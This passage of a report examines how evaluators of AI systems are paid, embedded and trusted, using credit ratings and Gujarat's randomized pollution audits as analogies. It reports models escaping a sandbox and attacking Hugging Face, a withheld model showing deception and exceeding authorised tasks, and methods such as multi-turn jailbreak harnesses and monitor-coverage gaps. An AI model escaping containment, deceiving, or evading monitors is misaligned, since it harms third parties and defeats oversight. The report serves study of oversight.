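Lizzeri's theory suggests that buyers should welcome more competition between examiners. Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when competition increased among credit rating agencies. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of corporate bonds, which are loans that companies sell to investors. A third agency, Fitch, then increased its share of ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others.

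Where Fitch gained more market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting both the interest rates investors demanded and defaults. In one analysis, where Fitch had a small share, companies that Standard & Poor's classed as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it classed as safe, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a large share.

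Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, though ratings shopping is another possible explanation. Competition could have the same effect on the refund agent's evaluator. If new competitors halved the business it would lose after exposure, from £1 million to £500,000, going easy on the maker would be profitable whenever the chance of exposure was below 32 per cent, rather than 16 per cent.

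Fitch might also have expanded in industries where defaults were already becoming harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn found evidence against this explanation: companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch expanded. They got similar evidence when they replaced Fitch's market share with one predicted from its position in 1995. Economists still disagree about the cause, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the same market because Fitch's share may reflect other differences between industries. For AI, the safer conclusion is that adding evaluators will not necessarily produce more honest reports while makers choose their own evaluators.

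### Random auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors comes from factory pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

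A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But auditors and plants told Duflo and colleagues that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants and changed the rules for them in four ways:

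1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks or so.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

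The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. The researchers also sent the colleges to some of these plants so they could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but 59 per cent of the re-checks found levels above it. Auditors reported levels just under the limit at 73 per cent of plants, while the re-checks found such levels at only 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

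The new rules made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, however. Under the new rules, auditors reported that 39 per cent of plants were just below the particle limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

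Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at plants with the new audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the research network behind the study, gives the fall as 28 per cent. The worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest reports seem to have had the most effect on the plants most likely to be punished. The regulator warned of closure or cut off the power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

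The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when pay began to depend on accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, an auditor who received a higher fee but faced no re-checks could still invent the readings.

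The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. They tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software to pick the auditors.

### A re-check for AI

The flat fee and random assignment would be the easiest parts to copy. AIUC could collect a standard fee from each maker and choose one of its accredited auditors at random. For more specialised tests, it would have to choose among evaluators with the right skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need a long time to learn about a client, as they might with a complicated AI system.

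For the re-check, a second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's tests on the same version of the agent. The scheme's organisers would choose the second evaluator and would not tell the first in advance which reports the second would check. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest having a separate auditor with the same access redo an audit.

AI agents can respond differently to the same message, so a small difference between the two results would prove little. If the first evaluator reports that the agent paid six of 200 fraudsters and the second finds that it paid ten of 200, chance could easily explain the gap. If the second finds that it paid 20, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the organisers should ask the first evaluator for its records. The maker would have to keep the tested version available, since an update could also explain the difference.

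If the first evaluator tried only crude frauds, a second evaluator sending the same messages would find few payouts and confirm a flattering result. The second evaluator therefore also needs time to try its own attacks on the agent. The Gujarat re-checkers had an easier job because they could measure the same pollutants at the same outlets. Brown told Fathom that repeatable tests of AI agents are "very, very difficult", partly because an agent can meet so many situations.

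Gujarat's plants also had to accept the auditor they were given, since the regulator could close a plant that filed no report. A maker that disliked random assignment, however, could leave AIUC-1 and seek a different certificate. Random assignment would work only if enough customers or insurers insisted on it, or a law required it.

### Who else could pay

Under Gujarat's current system, plants still pay a fixed fee for their audits, but they no longer choose the auditor. A company can therefore pay for an audit without controlling the auditor. Under other arrangements, someone else would pay, but each has drawbacks.

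| Source of money | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from the developer | The developer has the money and can spread the cost across its customers | The evaluator depends on the company it examines |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator needs no fee from the developer | Money is limited and follows donors' priorities |
| Relying parties, such as business customers | They want to know about faults | Each may wait for another to pay, and they may not be able to get access |
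| A pooled levy on developers | No developer can punish an evaluator by withholding its fee | Somebody must have the power to collect the money and share it out fairly |
| Insurers | They lose money if a report is too favourable | They have little interest in harms that they do not cover |
| Government | It can pay for tests that benefit the public | Taxpayers bear the cost, and political priorities may affect the tests |

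Brundage and colleagues write that philanthropy and payments from developers fund most evaluators of advanced models today. They list insurers, regulators, business customers, industry-wide levies, or some combination of these as other possible sources of money. They do not recommend any one funding arrangement, because there is little evidence about how well each works, but they call for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. Miles Brundage, the lead author, runs AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, which could all benefit from more money for evaluation.

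A small levy on developers could pay for a lot of tests. If developers with a combined revenue of £50 billion a year paid 0.1 per cent of it into a pool, the pool would receive £50 million a year. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, while METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff. Whoever manages the pool would also need to be independent, because if the largest developers ran it, they could choose lenient evaluators as a group.

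Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. An insurer that pays claims on the refund agent has good reason to want an accurate report, unless competition for customers leads it to keep its checks minimal. Business customers also have a direct interest in accuracy, but they would have trouble paying for tests before a model's release, when they may not yet know they will use it.

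Evaluators that continue to charge developers could at least avoid depending on one client. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17 per cent from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues note that such limits may be hard to meet with so few frontier developers, unless evaluators also do other kinds of work.

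### Accreditation, oversight and payment rules

Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business", so accreditors need to check that auditors follow the rules. Brown said accreditation is the first thing he would build. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification for evaluators of advanced AI, with additional ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. But Gujarat's auditors had to hold technical qualifications and renew their certification, yet many filed false readings. Accreditation can show that an evaluator knows how to test the refund agent, but the evaluator still has a reason to please the maker.

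An overseer of auditors would check the quality of their finished work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this for the auditors of publicly traded companies. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with the power to set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. Governments would give final approval to its standards, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of its board seats. Such a body could also organise the re-checks. Until legislators create one, Brundage and colleagues suggest that donors, investors, insurers and AI companies fund independent watchdogs to publish assessments of audit quality.

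Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an evaluator and a developer, address a different incentive. An evaluator's employee who hopes to work for a developer next year may be reluctant to criticise it, and a former employee of the developer may be judging friends' work. The drawback is that few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked at AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit.

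The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, contains rules on money for evaluators who work inside AI companies. The forum is a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Under the letter's conditions:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company.
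- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.
- Funding arrangements should give the evaluator confidence that its money will continue even if its findings are unflattering.

Under the letter's rules, a developer could pay a flat fee for an evaluation, but it could not also be an important customer for the evaluator's consulting or software. The rule on continued funding is the hardest to meet, because a flat fee does not help an evaluator that expects to lose next year's contract. A developer could meet this rule by paying several years' fees in advance to an independent trustee, though the letter does not prescribe a method. The signatories include leaders of evaluation organisations, who have an interest in secure funding as well as in credible reports.

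### Dependence without fees

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to test its models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators depend on good relations with developers for access to future models, which could discourage them from publishing findings that embarrass a developer. If a charity pays an evaluator to test a new model before its release, the developer cannot cut the evaluator's fee, but it can decline to share the next model. An evaluator known for its early tests would then be much less useful to its donors.

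An evaluator can also come to depend on a developer for computing power. A serious test of an advanced model may require many thousands of runs, and the developer could provide the computing power for free. If the evaluator could not afford to replace it, it would have as much reason to keep the developer happy as if the developer had paid it in cash. A levy or a government grant would need to cover computing costs as well as salaries.

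The problems caused by personal ties are harder to solve with money. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo warns that evaluators who work in a developer's office and go to its Friday drinks may come to see its staff as friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture", in which outsiders adopt the outlook of the people they are supposed to examine. Rotating evaluators regularly would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to learn how the company and its systems work.

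## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

The retailer can turn down a refund agent, try a rival product, or run its own tests with made-up customers. These options are much weaker against frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Only a handful of these companies exist, so a customer who demands better evidence has few alternatives.

Much of the possible harm would also fall on people who never bought anything. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had used a previously unknown security flaw to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely. The models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Customers could not have prevented this by refusing to buy, because the models were running in OpenAI's own environment.

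The best evidence about such risks is in training records, monitoring logs and unreleased models, all of which the developer controls. A regulator could choose and pay the evaluator, but the developer would still have to give the evaluator access.

### What an evaluator can learn inside a developer

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of scheming, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other things. But most outside evaluators have worked through an external interface, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. They send requests to the model and study its responses.

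GovAI describes an embedded assessment as one that gives independent evaluators "employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff, and documentation". Companies and evaluators also use the term for narrower arrangements, in which outside staff work inside the developer but see only some of its systems and records.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what tests of a finished model can miss. A model might do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on how the company supervises the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

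An evaluator who can only send requests through the public interface cannot measure how well a developer monitors its own staff's use of AI agents. Suppose monitoring software catches 90 per cent of serious misbehaviour by the agents in the sessions it covers. If it covers only 60 per cent of sessions, and misbehaviour is equally common in the others, it catches 54 per cent overall. An evaluator working inside the company could check coverage by comparing the monitoring logs with a full list of sessions, and check the detection rate by staging some misbehaviour.

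METR had done some of this work before the chief executives made their pledges. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave it access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and then a public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. This suits risks from internal use, since that use can begin months before a release.

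### The pledges and pilots of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of "employee-like access" on 12 September (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three are evaluators that had worked with frontier developers before. The fourth, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

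| Organisation | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal workings | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
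| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no fee |

Apollo Research needs access inside OpenAI to assess some of the claims it has been given. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, the claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. An outsider with access to a model could start testing the second claim, but the first requires training records and the third requires logs of how OpenAI's staff used the models. OpenAI has agreed to supply training data, saved versions of models from different points in training, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged.

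Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to assurance. It will publish some findings, but it mainly aims to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. The prospect of a sale that large would matter far more to an evaluator's owners than any testing fee.

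OpenAI presents the pilots as part of its commitments under a White House accord it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord originally had no deadlines, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since agreed to some. By 31 December 2026, each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

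The accord is voluntary and sets no date for auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, long before outsiders learned anything about its models. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the usual incentive to please its client. The accord creates some demand for auditors at companies that had no embedded evaluators, but its effect will depend on what the contracts let auditors see and publish.

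### Six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce published the terms of its pilot with OpenAI on 13 November in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December to study the company's alignment evaluations, the tests it runs after training to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Transluce wants to know how well these tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task.

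The team will have access to a few models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can read their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. It will also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and OpenAI's written arguments that its models are safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

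OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace, but pays no fee to Transluce or its staff. The lack of a fee removes the most obvious reason to please the company, though Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible concerns when outsiders will handle unreleased models, but being able to reject individual examiners gives OpenAI some influence over who examines it.

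The largest restrictions concern publication. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, Transluce may say so publicly. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models.

If OpenAI's tests missed 5 per cent of deceptive answers from a released model and 30 per cent of those from an internal one, Transluce could publish only the first figure. A reader might reasonably conclude that the tests work well in general. Much of the argument for embedding evaluators concerns what models do before release, so this restriction keeps some of the most useful evidence from the public.

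Transluce will give its unredacted findings both to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee supposedly has the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. If it uses that power, a finding that the public never sees could still change what OpenAI does, but an insurer or a business customer would have to trust the committee to act on the finding.

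Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard made for that purpose by the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's open letter on embedded evaluators includes the rules on money described earlier. If the other organisations also used AEF-1, readers could compare the conditions behind each report. Those conditions matter because a finding of "no serious problems" means more from a team that could search freely than from one that saw a few selected files.

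### Disagreements over access

Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics emphasise the gap between the pilots' terms and Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages.

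Von Arx's objection concerns problems that evaluators do not yet know exist. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if it suspects the document exists. But an employee might mention over lunch that a monitor often breaks, or complain about it in a message to a colleague, and the evaluator would then know where to look.

Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research verifies it independently. For example, an engineer might say that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are outside the agreed access, Apollo Research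 can report that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said. The rule guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact, but it also gives the company being evaluated a say in which statements count as evidence.

Apollo Research has defended the pilot partly because it has the right to explain the pilot's limits, a right that its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo has also said that the terms fall short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale think the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive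 finding.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI fired in the autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knows how such investigations work from the inside because he was the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. However, his recent firing may also lead him to judge OpenAI harshly.

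OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said that assessors would have "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" that its researchers use. The claim about standards is only partly right. AEF-1 and the forum's open letter already existed, but no law or industry body required OpenAI to follow them.

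Starting small has practical advantages, because an outsider with free access to internal messages would see trade secrets, personal information and details that could help an attacker, and a leak could make other developers less willing to take part. GovAI argues that embedding can make access safer, because evaluators can work under the developer's own security controls. It recommends starting now with the monitoring of internal AI agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. But it also wants continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months, which is far more than a six-week pilot provides.

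Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots but says they do not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. The pilots could produce evidence that no outsider has had before, and readers will be able to see some of the limits. Whether the pilots lead to wider access should become clearer in 2027, when Transluce and OpenAI plan their next assessment.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

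METR has completed a large assessment at Anthropic of whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. Evaluators could not determine this by testing a released model. If AI is having this effect, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than developers or governments expect.

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on model performance, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to them.

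METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI. On these estimates, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

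Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

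The range is so wide that readers would want to see what else persuaded METR, but they mostly can't. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

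Anthropic's reason is plausible. If METR had found that a particular way of using AI in research saved months of work, publishing that finding could accelerate the development that worries METR. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The same rule would also let a company withhold evidence out of self-interest, and an outsider could not tell the difference. The public gets an informed opinion from an independent group, which is more than Anthropic's word alone, but nobody else can redo the analysis.

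METR's access mattered most when it compared Anthropic's public statements with the company's private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic published a risk report in August that acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. METR read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

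A gap of 0.03 matters here because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. They disagreed about whether those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR thought plausible. Someone who read only the public report would not have known how close that judgment was.

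On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. The timing suggests METR's work may have played some part, but Anthropic's stated reason does not establish that.

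An earlier review, METR (2026), found a simpler error in Anthropic's February risk report, which relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model Claude Opus 4.6. The report had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, but found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR also reviewed a planned revision, so the outside criticism came before the company changed its account of the evidence.

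### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

Giving evaluators inside access does little for the public if developers ignore the results. The broadest study of whether developers act on them is *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026.

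Many of these findings did not call for a response. Using frontier developers' published safety frameworks as the standard, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. The response had to be a mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to explicitly attribute it to the finding.

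The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86 per cent. Governments did not do much better, with some documented use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

The 86 per cent figure counts problems without a documented response, and developers may have fixed some of them. Suppose an evaluator reports that a certain phrase gets a model to give dangerous instructions. The developer might block the phrase within a day and never mention it, because an announcement could help people get round the new safeguard. Or it might announce a general improvement without crediting the evaluator. Neither would count as a documented response, nor would a public reply that the researchers judged too weak or vague.

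A little arithmetic shows how far the true rate could be from the published one. The researchers found adequate responses to 25 findings, or 14 per cent. If developers publicly credit an evaluator for only a fraction *d* of the problems they properly fix, the share they actually fix is

14% ÷ *d*.

Developers fix 28 per cent of the problems if they document half of their fixes, and 70 per cent if they document one in five. Nobody outside the companies knows *d*, the share of fixes they document, so the study cannot establish which figure is closer. Developers may also have responded to some of the most recent findings after data collection ended.

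The study might also understate how much outside evaluators achieve overall, because it covers published evaluations. Some of the most useful outside work happens in private before a release, as when the British and American government institutes found problems that developers then fixed. A developer has more reason to act at that stage, since it can still change the model before customers depend on it.

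A developer's silence is still a problem for a relying party, such as an insurer deciding whether to cover a company that uses one of these models. The insurer needs to know whether the developer fixed a known weakness. If it finds no response, it can't distinguish a quiet repair from neglect, and it may have to assume the weakness remains or pay for another test. The study is good evidence that the public record seldom shows whether a weakness was fixed, though it is weak evidence about what developers do in private.

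The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. For example, a developer might have 60 days to state whether it has fixed a serious problem, disputes the finding or accepts the risk, and the evaluator would then repeat the test. Developers could put the outcome on record while keeping sensitive details confidential. Stephen Casper co-wrote both this study and the GovAI paper in favour of embedded assessments, so the two sets of recommendations are not wholly independent.

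Developers sometimes act on bad test results even when doing so hurts their business. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

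The Belfer Center study could not have counted this decision, which OpenAI made after August, following its own tests. The decision shows that a frontier developer does not always release what it builds. But it reveals little about how OpenAI would have treated the same finding from outside evaluators, who usually see a model later than the company's staff and have no say in its release.

It also leaves outsiders with questions, such as how badly GPT-6.1 Astra missed the standard and whether GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor OpenAI released in November, passed the same tests. An embedded evaluator could find out by running both models through the tests. Under terms like Transluce's, it could publish the results for GPT-6.2 Astra but not for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI never released that model.

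## What a test report can establish

Even an evaluator with complete access has to turn its findings into a conclusion somebody else can use. The retailer has one such conclusion, that the refund agent paid six of 200 fraudulent requests, but it can't judge that figure without knowing how the evaluator produced it.

### The parts of a result

What a test result means depends on the claim it is meant to support, the system tested, the tasks, the harness, the budget, the scoring and the date. The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its instructions, tools, memory and rules for retrying. The budget is the effort the test allows, measured in attempts, time, money or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes). In the table, one part of the refund test changes at a time while the result stays at six of 200.

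| Part | Original test | Changed test | What six of 200 would then mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent rarely pays fraudsters | The agent handles refunds well | Very little, because the test included no honest customers |
| System | The agent has a £100 refund limit | The agent has no limit | The same number of payouts could cost far more |
| Tasks | New messages based on real frauds | Messages from a public list | The maker may have trained the agent to refuse these messages |
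| Harness | The agent starts afresh with each message | The agent remembers the conversation | The result also covers frauds that develop over several messages |
| Budget | One attempt at each fraud | 20 attempts at each fraud | The agent is much harder to defraud |
| Scoring | Only money paid counts | Promises to pay count too | The retailer may have lost money in fewer than six cases |
| Date | Last week | Last year | The agent now on sale may be a different version |

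The budget of attempts per request can greatly affect a test's result. If every fraudulent request had an independent 3 per cent chance of success on each attempt, 20 attempts would produce at least one payout for 46 per cent of the requests, or about 91 of the 200. If the agent always paid the same six requests and no others, extra attempts would make no difference. An evaluator who tries each request once can't tell these two agents apart.

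Test results can differ between versions of a product that share a name. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In AISI's tests, a later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts at a range that no model had completed before.

Developers and sellers can also claim more than a test result supports. The benchmark GPQA, for example, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get only 65 per cent of them right. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer questions of this kind. Such a score is weaker evidence about other sciences, and little evidence that the model has general graduate-level reasoning ability.

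### Ability, resistance to attack and comparison

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between claims that a system can do something, claims that its safeguards resist attack, and claims that it performs better than another system, each of which needs a different test.

To find out whether a model can do something, an evaluator should give it the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but not how reliably.

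A test of safeguards needs to use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could make. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts found one method that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a harness that kept applying the method throughout a conversation. If they had just typed in single questions, they might have shown only that the safeguards stopped simple attacks.

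A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have worked on a weak system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) therefore recommends trying the same attack on a model known to have the problem. Suppose an attack defrauds 90 per cent of weak refund agents and 10 per cent of strong ones. If it fails against a new agent, the odds that the agent is weak fall by a factor of nine. If the attack also defrauds 85 per cent of strong agents, its failure reduces those odds by only a third. A high success rate on weak systems can therefore be misleading unless the evaluator also reports how often the attack works on strong ones.

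To compare two systems, a tester must use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either one harness or a fixed set of harnesses. Even then, the choice of test can hide a difference. In OpenAI's report on its o3 model, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, in which the models had to choose one correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that the test's creators later used a harder version, in which the models had to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

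Comparisons also need more trials than many people expect. Suppose one agent pays 1 per cent of fraudsters and a rival pays 0.5 per cent. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator would need about 3,679 trials of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator can make the comparison somewhat more precise by giving both agents the same requests and comparing their responses on each one. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), this removes a third of the variance in the estimated difference, because the same questions tend to be hard for both systems.

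### What 300 trials without a failure rule out

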